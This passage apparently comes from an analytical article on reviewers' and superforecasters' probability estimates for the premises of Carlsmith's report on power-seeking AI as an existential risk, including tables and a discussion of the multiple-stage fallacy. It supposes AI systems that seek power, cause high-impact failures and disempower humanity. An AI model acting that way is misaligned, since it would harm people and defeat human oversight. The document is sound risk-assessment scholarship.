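Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to read a draft of the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published most of the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and later added others. The named reviewers are Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad, Garfinkel, Soares, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and David Wallace. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. Carlsmith also mentions an economist who declined to make a review public. Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, so they are not a representative sample of experts.

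In the table below, the third column of figures is the product of the first two. The last column is each reviewer's overall probability of existential catastrophe by 2070, which some reviewers did not calculate from their premises.

| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
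| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

The anonymous computer scientist gave premise 4 a probability of more than 80% and premise 5 far less than 1%. Soares merged the later premises into one, gave it 95%, and put the overall risk above 77%.

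The overall figures are a poor guide to what people think about power-seeking. Lifland and Wallace almost agree on premises 4 and 5, but Lifland's total is 15 times Wallace's, mainly because Wallace gives only a 10% chance that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070. Thorstad, a prominent critic, still gives premise 4 a 30% chance, but that figure assumes that premise 3 is true, which he gives a 0.1% chance.

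Looking at one premise alone can also be misleading. The engineer and Aschenbrenner disagree sharply about both premises, yet their products are similar (9% and 13%) because each is optimistic about a different stage. The engineer expects people to respond to early warnings and so prevent high-impact failures, but thinks disempowerment would be likely if such failures happened anyway, because that response would have failed. Aschenbrenner thinks high-impact failures are fairly likely, but expects people to be able to correct them.

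Different readings of a premise could produce a similar pattern. Carlsmith warns that people who disagree about one of his premises may not have the same thing in mind, and he considers the overall probability of disempowerment less ambiguous. It therefore makes sense to compare the products of people's premise probabilities first. If two people agree on the product but not on the premises, they may be drawing the line between the premises in different places. Levinstein's 80% likewise does not conflict with the 25% that he and Rushing gave, because the 25% was for a more threatening kind of power-seeking and did not assume that premise 3 was true.

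### What the superforecasters thought

The forecasting company Good Judgment put similar questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the median of their final forecasts in May 2023.

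| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% |
| 4 | 65% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% |
| 6 | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build APS systems, and that safe ones would be much harder to build. But they thought premises 4 and 5, which cover what would follow, were much less likely. Their medians for the two together give 0.25 × 0.05, or about 1.3%, about a twentieth of Carlsmith's 26%.

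The superforecasters' figures are lower than Carlsmith's for both premise 4 and premise 5. A different reading of premise 4 can't explain this, because a stricter reading would make premise 4 less likely but premise 5 more likely, and a weaker reading would do the reverse. So the superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith about what is likely to happen.

The superforecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. When they worked alone, their probabilities for premise 4 ranged from 0.001% to 100%, and for premise 5 from roughly zero to 70%. On a separate question, the group gave a 6% chance that loss of control over artificial general intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming such AI exists by 2070. The longer period and the assumption that the technology exists both raise this figure relative to their 1%.

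Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view. He did not find the arguments in their reviews very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future, where they have less of a track record. But he accepted that he should be somewhat less confident, because he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him. He also pointed out that premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant.

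The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the results give us no reason to trust one over the other. Forecasting the next three years is also a very different task from forecasting 2070.

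### Do six premises make the total too low?

Several reviewers suspected that multiplying so many probabilities had biased the total downwards, a problem that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may be reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, even when one is justified. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* noted that if we add ten conditions that are practically certain but give each only 99%, the total drops by about a tenth. People may also fail to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. For example, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, people's precautions have failed badly, which should make us more worried about premise 5.

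Some of the reviewers' figures suggest such a bias. Garfinkel's probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.4%, but he wrote that he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's multiply to about 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. Both gaps are in the direction the objection predicts, but they don't show whether the product or the direct guess is more accurate.

Carlsmith answers that using fewer premises has its own danger, because it can hide how many things must go wrong. In an appendix he restates the argument with only three premises:

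- people will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost (65%);
- safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%);
- unsafe ones, once deployed, will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

This again gives about 5%. He also rewrites the premises as predictions that things will go well, and gets about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He admits that these checks do little to remove the bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He had also tried to make his figures consistent across the versions, so their agreement is weak evidence that 5% is right. In a later exchange with Garfinkel, he said he too was sympathetic to the idea that the structure had lowered the estimates.

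The bias could also distort a comparison between wordings. Suppose we make premise 4 so strict that its probability falls to 0.27. For the product to remain 0.26, the next step needs a probability of about 0.96. Someone reluctant to go above 0.80 would get a product of 0.22 instead, and might conclude from the stricter wording that the risk is smaller.
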